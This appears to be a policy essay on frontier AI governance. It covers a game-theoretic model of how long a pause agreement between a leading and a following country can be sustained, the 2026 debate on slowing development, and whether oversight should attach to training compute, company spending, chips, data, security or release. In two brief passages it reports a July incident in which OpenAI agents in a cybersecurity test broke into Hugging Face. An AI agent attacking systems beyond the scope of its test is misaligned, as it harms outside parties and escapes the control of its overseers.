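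(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 32%.

If inspectors find a secret program at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, mw must be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27 times m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation, so m can't exceed 0.056. The countries therefore need at least 6.9 months to have a 32% chance of detecting cheating.

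At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret, more than the 6.9 months the agreement requires. But both countries' compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret program that starts later can move faster. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. It drops below the required 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which the agreement is no longer supportable.

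The result changes greatly when the follower has more compute. The first column below shows the compute needed for the follower's own research, using Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute.

| Follower's compute compared with the leader's | Share of its progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start, months | Last month in which an agreement is supportable |
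|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 7% | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 6.0 | Never |
| 100% | 0% | 4.4 | Never |

The 18.9-month figure is an illustration rather than a forecast. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, assumed that compute doubles every six months, and invented the values of cooperation, cheating and racing and the cost of monitoring. Halving the monitoring cost keeps the agreement supportable until month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

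The baseline also seems to give the follower too little compute to represent China. If Chinese developers have between a ninth and a fifth of American compute, interpolating between Gan's cases gives an agreement lasting only about two to six months. Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposal that Gan's test is meant for, includes a five-year pause, which would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on the growth of compute. If neither country's compute grew, the catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause. Inspectors under Plan A would already count chips and audit data centres, so they could check such a limit too.

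Gan's model is about countries, but the same problem would arise between companies. The leading American laboratories are much closer to each other in compute than the two countries are, so a company that paused alone would soon lose its lead. A pause would also bring more developers to the frontier. In September 2026, Z.ai was about nine months behind. If the frontier stopped moving, Z.ai would reach it in about 18 months with u equal to 4, so a long agreement among the six current developers would eventually have to include others.

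### The 2026 debate on pacing

Pacing means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than the developers could. In June, Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called for "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development in a post published by Anthropic, Quartz (2026) reported. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools needed for a slowdown, though they did not ask for an immediate one. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

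On 12 September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei urged the AI industry to slow down. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk quickly agreed, while President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. Amodei proposed independent safety evaluations, common standards and global coordination, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down* (2026).

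The first formal result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. As Gan describes it, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit speed. Of the six frontier developers, only the two Chinese ones, Moonshot and Alibaba, did not sign it. In Gan's model the accord doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from speed as before. The audits could still make development safer.

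Much of the opposition to pacing comes from fear of losing to China. Parrack, of the research group Forethought, replies that the main American advantage is having nine times as much compute, rather than a lead of a few months. The United States could limit the compute used for research and continue to deploy AI widely. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. The American laboratory could therefore slow its research somewhat without falling behind. Parrack adds that pacing may cause little delay overall, because safety failures have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and that it would give laboratories time to protect their models from theft.

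Parrack also calculates that if China used half its compute for research and one American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for deployment as China. If four American laboratories each matched it, the ratio would still be 14.

Gan's model supports the idea that a leading developer could slow down and stay ahead, but not if it stopped alone for a long time. In the model, a leader can't be overtaken if it uses at least as much compute for research as the follower does. If the follower has between a ninth and a fifth of the leader's compute and uses half of it for research, the leader needs to use only about 6% to 10% of its own. But its lead would shrink, leaving it less time to respond to a surprise.

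Parrack considers three objections: China might pool its compute when the United States can't, export controls might fail, and the United States might lose its lead by accident. Pooling seems the most serious, because a single national project with all of China's chips could have had more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, while American developers compete and don't share their chips. Export controls affect how much compute China could pool. The January rules could allow 890,000 H200s, which would increase China's estimated 2.4 million H100-equivalents by more than a third. The United States could also plausibly lose its lead by accident, because nobody can measure a lead of a few months precisely.

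### Whether a slowdown would protect the largest companies

Critics also say that pacing would benefit the companies that propose it. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports their concern that a slowdown would consolidate the leaders' power just as many others are trying to catch up. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, said Amodei's earlier proposal to let governments block dangerous models was likely to attract similar accusations.

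Whether the critics are right depends on how the rule limits research compute. Suppose every developer could use at most 10% of its compute for research. With the stocks of late 2025, OpenAI could use about 174,000 H100-equivalents and xAI about 62,000, so the largest developer would keep its advantage. If the limit were 60,000 H100-equivalents for everyone, both could do the same amount of research, and xAI would have a better chance of catching up. The leaders would probably prefer the percentage limit.

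An agreement that leaves out followers lets them catch up, which gives the leaders less reason to comply, but one that includes followers may stop them from challenging the leaders. Pacing also allows the leaders to keep selling their current models to many customers while spending less on research. The criticism is therefore a good reason to object to some forms of pacing, but it doesn't show that the danger is exaggerated or that every limit would protect incumbents.

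### The advantages and dangers of having few developers

An agreement is easier to negotiate and check when there are few developers. Six developers form 15 pairs in which each might suspect the other of cheating, while the 13 developers listed for September 2026 form 78. Gan cites Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, who found that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large interest.

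Armstrong and colleagues go further and recommend encouraging teams to merge. Their model supports this because it counts only the risk of an AI disaster. A single company that succeeds safely gets the best possible score, whatever it then does with its power. Korinek and Vipra warn about this kind of power and see competition policy as a check on it. We therefore can't use race models to determine the best number of developers. They give a reason to reach an agreement while there are few developers, but a poor reason to merge companies that can still compete with and watch one another.

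Competition law limits what the companies can agree among themselves. If competitors jointly delay better models, customers get less than they would under competition, much as when firms agree to restrict output. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance that qualifying joint research and standard-setting fall under the rule of reason, meaning a court weighs an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition. That may protect shared safety tests more than it protects a private promise to slow down. The White House Accord doesn't limit the speed of development, but the law firm Crowell & Moring says it may still raise concerns because its signatories will "meet regularly to establish standards".

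The current developers could probably agree on safety tests and audits, as the four American ones largely have. A lasting limit on the pace of development is much less likely unless a government imposes it, since each company would gain by breaking a voluntary one. A government rule would also reduce the competition-law problem, provided it covered research and safety but not prices.

An American rule would not bind Moonshot or Alibaba, so the limit would also need China's agreement. *The IAEA Solution* analyses one way to get a follower to accept such a limit. The follower gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. For AI, the leader would have to choose those discoveries carefully, because methods that make training more efficient would help the follower catch up if the agreement failed.

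## Choosing what oversight should attach to

A government that wants to supervise frontier development needs a legal test for whom to supervise. The test can be based on a model's training compute, the company developing it, the company's chips or cloud contracts, its data, the security of its methods and weights, or the release of a model. Which test works best depends on what keeps newcomers out. If nobody can build a dangerous model without enormous compute, a rule based on compute will cover every developer that matters, but it will miss more of them each year if better methods soon allow the same model to be trained with much less.

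### The rules in force

Most current laws use training compute. The numbers of developers in this table are the author's estimates for late 2026.

| Rule | Test | Date | Developers reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk | Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 | 6–15 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 | 3–6 |
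| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force from 1 January 2027 | 3–6 |
| US federal access before release | No published test | Began in June 2026 | At least 2 |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. A provider can try to show that its model does not, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable. Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Kumar and Manning expected 77 models above the threshold by the end of 2026. If each developer has trained about eight of them, the threshold covers about ten developers, with a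 range of 6 to 15 based on their 90% interval.

New York requires every developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer must also register and publish a safety framework if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). California uses the same compute and revenue tests, and a similar law in Illinois takes effect in 2027.

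*紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as developers that New York's law covers. xAI is probably a fifth, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is right, and Alibaba could be a sixth. The revenue test exempts some organisations that could afford a large run. At the March contract price, 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million. Safe Superintelligence could pay for several such runs with the money it has raised, before earning any revenue, and would not have to publish a safety framework.

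The United States had no federal law with general rules for private AI systems as of 4 November, according to 張. A June executive order instead set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A legal analysis published by Lawfare in October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result licensing in practice.

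ARI's policy blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, goes further, describing the administration as regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI are the two developers known to have changed a release, but without a published test, nobody outside the government can say how many other developers the test covers.

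### Training compute

The case for compute thresholds is mostly practical. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* argues that training compute is relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and that a high threshold exempts small developers because only large ones can afford training runs that exceed it. The rule can also apply before a dangerous model exists, because developers plan their compute in advance. Heim and Koessler add that compute tracks risk, since models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. *Measuring Training Compute*, from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, suggests using compute as one of several triggers for testing a model directly until capability thresholds are ready.

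These arguments were strongest when pretraining on ever more compute drove most progress. As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out, regulators could then see who was scaling up by watching who bought chips and energy, and could roughly predict what the next model could do. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 weakened the link between pretraining compute and capability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of the smaller o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

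Training compute is also hard to define. A regulator must decide whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, to run the part of a failed training run that the developer had to repeat, and to run a model that keeps learning after release. If two states decide differently, the same model could be covered in one and not in the other. Developers could also count their compute in ways that keep them just below the threshold.

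The most important weakness is that a fixed threshold loses track of any particular capability as methods improve. If compute efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take

10^26/3^t

after t years. That is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. A developer could then train an equally dangerous model with a ninth of the compute that California's and New York's laws require, and a few weeks later it would be below the EU's threshold too. If efficiency grows only 2.1-fold a year, the tenfold fall takes 3.1 years.

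Lowering a compute threshold each year would keep it tied to the same capability. But the largest runs are growing, so a threshold meant for the leading developers would have to rise. This table starts both kinds of threshold at 10^26 FLOP and uses the 4.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI projected for the largest run.

| Years from now | Threshold that follows a fixed capability | Threshold that follows the largest run |
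|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.7 × 10^27 FLOP |

The leaders' training runs now use 190 times the compute needed to reproduce what they did two years ago, so no single compute threshold can both identify the leaders and cover everyone who can reproduce that earlier work. Kumar and Manning's relative threshold, which covers models within a factor of ten of the largest in training compute, keeps the number of covered models steady. But it only identifies the leaders, and the regulator has to know how large the largest run was.

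New evidence suggests that the state thresholds already miss important models. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left a July incident unregulated, in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

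The word "most" matters because, as a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out, Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Fable, may have used more. If so, the state laws cover Anthropic as a company, but duties that apply to individual models don't cover many of the models it sells.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this is about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models and would burden smaller companies, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October he had warned that an Anthropic-written draft bill with the same threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech,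 Sacks Warns* (2026).

If McCandlish is right, the hundredfold gap Sacks describes is too large for most Claude models. A training run of 10^25 FLOP now costs about $16 million, or perhaps $70 million to $170 million a year with the experiments that support it. Few start-ups spend that much, but the cost falls every year, so Sacks' point about small companies will become more serious. A size test would protect them, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the law has a good one.

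### The company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make company size the main test. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this with banking, where products change quickly and the rules depend partly on the size of the bank. By contrast, a drug stays much the same once it is on sale, and a regulator can approve it as a product.

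They also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might fail to guard a valuable training method, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check. It might run hundreds of small models that together are more dangerous than one large model. Rules that apply only to models above a threshold don't address these cases.

The costs of entry support this approach. Working at the American leaders' scale costs at least $10 billion a year, and the final training run is only a small part of that. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, enough for about 60 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. A newcomer competing at this scale would pass $1 billion in spending long before it reached the frontier, so the regulator would have time to prepare.

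The test would probably cover 8 to 12 companies worldwide. The five American laboratories with the most compute would qualify, and Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Alibaba most likely would too. Some of these companies are well behind the frontier, but they have enough chips to become frontier developers, so it is reasonable to watch them.

The main weakness of a spending test is that it could miss efficient followers. MiniMax and Z.ai were both spending at a rate below $1 billion a year, according to their 2025 accounts, and a spending test alone could miss a company like these that gets close to the leaders by copying them. The test would also have to define which spending counts, since Google and Meta do a lot of AI research for search and advertising. This seems easier than defining training compute, because the leaders spend so much more than $1 billion that small accounting choices wouldn't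 change who is covered.

A law can use both tests. It could cover any company that spends $1 billion, as well as any company that trains a model above a compute threshold or has a model that matches the best models of six months earlier on agreed benchmarks. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a model could trigger duties for the whole company, but they warn against using dangerous capabilities as the trigger, because developers would have a reason not to look for them. A test of general ability avoids most of this problem, since developers want to score well on it.

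Rules can cover the right companies and still be too lax. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* observes that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the state laws' focus on transparency as the right start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

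One proposal is to have an industry body, called a self-regulatory organisation, write stricter rules that would legally bind all frontier developers. As Lawfare describes it, a government agency would supervise the body, and developers could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect the industry to control the body. This worry is more serious because a body with only four American frontier developers would depend heavily on each of them for expertise.

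### Chips, data, security and release

Rules on chips and cloud services make sense if compute is the limiting input, as it is for most outsiders. A few companies sell or rent most AI chips, and they can tell a regulator who is gathering enough chips for a large training run before it starts. But most AI compute is probably outside the leading laboratories, so these rules also affect many customers with no interest in frontier models. The rules also become weaker as better methods reduce the compute needed. Completing 10^26 FLOP in three months takes about 32,000 H100s, while 10^25 takes about 3,200, which would be much easier to hide. For this reason, backslashN thinks McCandlish's figures are bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute.

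Most of the evidence suggests that a lack of data doesn't keep companies out, which weakens the case for attaching oversight to data. Data-sharing orders like the one against Google help competitors enter, but they don't help a regulator supervise them. The case for guarding a few dangerous datasets is stronger. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of non-public data on how to create biological threats, which could make an otherwise weak model dangerous. A rule for such data would cover the laboratories and agencies that hold it, but it wouldn't address models that learn to attack computers from ordinary code.

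Security rules deserve more attention than they get, because a rich outsider lacks know-how and finished weights. According to Bot Mutiny, New York's law counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer might not have to report a theft under that provision until someone is hurt. Better security would slow the spread of secret methods, but not of published ones, and it can't stop employees from taking what they know to a new job.

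Governments can also regulate release, as the American arrangements do. This matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are published. In July the Trump administration considered limits on such models, and Nvidia organised an open letter opposing the limits. OpenAI and Google signed late and Anthropic did not sign, according to Masnick (2026). An American rule could stop companies in the United States from publishing weights or using Chinese ones, but it couldn't stop Chinese developers from publishing theirs.

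Release rules also come too late for models that a company uses internally. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November. The November model is clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a check just before release would not have prevented the attack.

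### Supervising the few and preparing for the many

Many proposals would have a regulator closely supervise the few companies at the frontier, because they reach new dangerous capabilities first, and apply lighter rules to everyone else. The government would use the time before followers catch up to prepare. For instance, if a new model can find serious flaws in common software, its developer could give it to the people who maintain that software before anyone else has a model as good.

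How much supervisors can do depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best models. In cyber capabilities, open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best released ones. A supervisor that can see internal models gets more warning. Anthropic's August model was still unreleased in early December, which adds almost four months. If open-weight developers take as long as before to catch up after a release, the supervisor would have about 8 to 11 months before anyone could download a comparable model. It would take longer before a small company could afford to train one from scratch.

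Eight months may be enough to repair widely used software, but not to replace old equipment in hospitals or power stations. Some dangers may have no good defence, however long the warning. An American agency can't inspect Moonshot or Alibaba, either of which could be the first to reach a dangerous capability. If a follower found a much more efficient method, it could overtake the supervised companies while still under the lighter rules.

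Fogelson and colleagues' distinction between bounded and unbounded measures matters here too. For a capability with a natural maximum, supervising the leaders helps only temporarily. After that, governments would need either to get many developers to comply or to enforce rules through the hardware itself, which would take new technology and a lot of political will. Where the leaders stay ahead, close supervision remains useful, and defenders could use the leaders' models against attackers who have only weaker ones.

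Two-tier oversight is still the best fit for an industry with about six leaders and many followers. It does not remove the need for defences that work against everyone, because its second part consists almost entirely of building them. New York's extra duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue are a simple version of the first part. The state laws do much less to build those defences.

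### Publishing training compute

As long as developers keep their training compute secret, outsiders can't check which developers any of these thresholds covers. On 7 December, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) argued in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that the law should require companies to publish each model's training compute. Epoch AI had earlier made a similar request to researchers in *Please Report Your Compute*.

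Outside estimates of compute can be off by a factor of 30 or more, which makes them too rough to replace companies' own figures. If Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 is off by that much, the true figure could be 2.2 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold, or 2 × 10^27, about 20 times California's. Ritchie also points out that half of the models in the data have no estimate, and that companies have published no figure for any of the leading ones. She argues that companies could publish these figures immediately because they already have to track compute for regulators.

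McCandlish accepts that publishing puts Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage but thinks the issue now matters more. His statement shows that even a vague figure can be useful, since it changed our understanding of which companies the state laws cover. But people could easily misread it, because the figure of under $160 million for a final run, like DeepSeek's $5.6 million, covers only a fraction of the cost of entry. Published figures would need a common method of counting, or companies would count synthetic data and repeated runs in whatever way suited them.

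Developers have started to publish other measurements. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's pretraining losses in November and proposed using them to set limits for pacing. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, so a limit on loss doesn't weaken as methods improve, as a compute threshold does. But pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes, and a developer could stay within the limit while making its models much more capable in post-training.

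A regulator would learn more from a company's total compute than from the compute used in any single training run. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first snapshot of the company's own allocation and plans for outside evaluators to monitor such figures. Audited totals would be harder to manipulate than the figure for one model, because moving work from one training run to another wouldn't change them. They would also reveal a company building up enough research compute to join the frontier before it had trained a model large enough for any law to cover.
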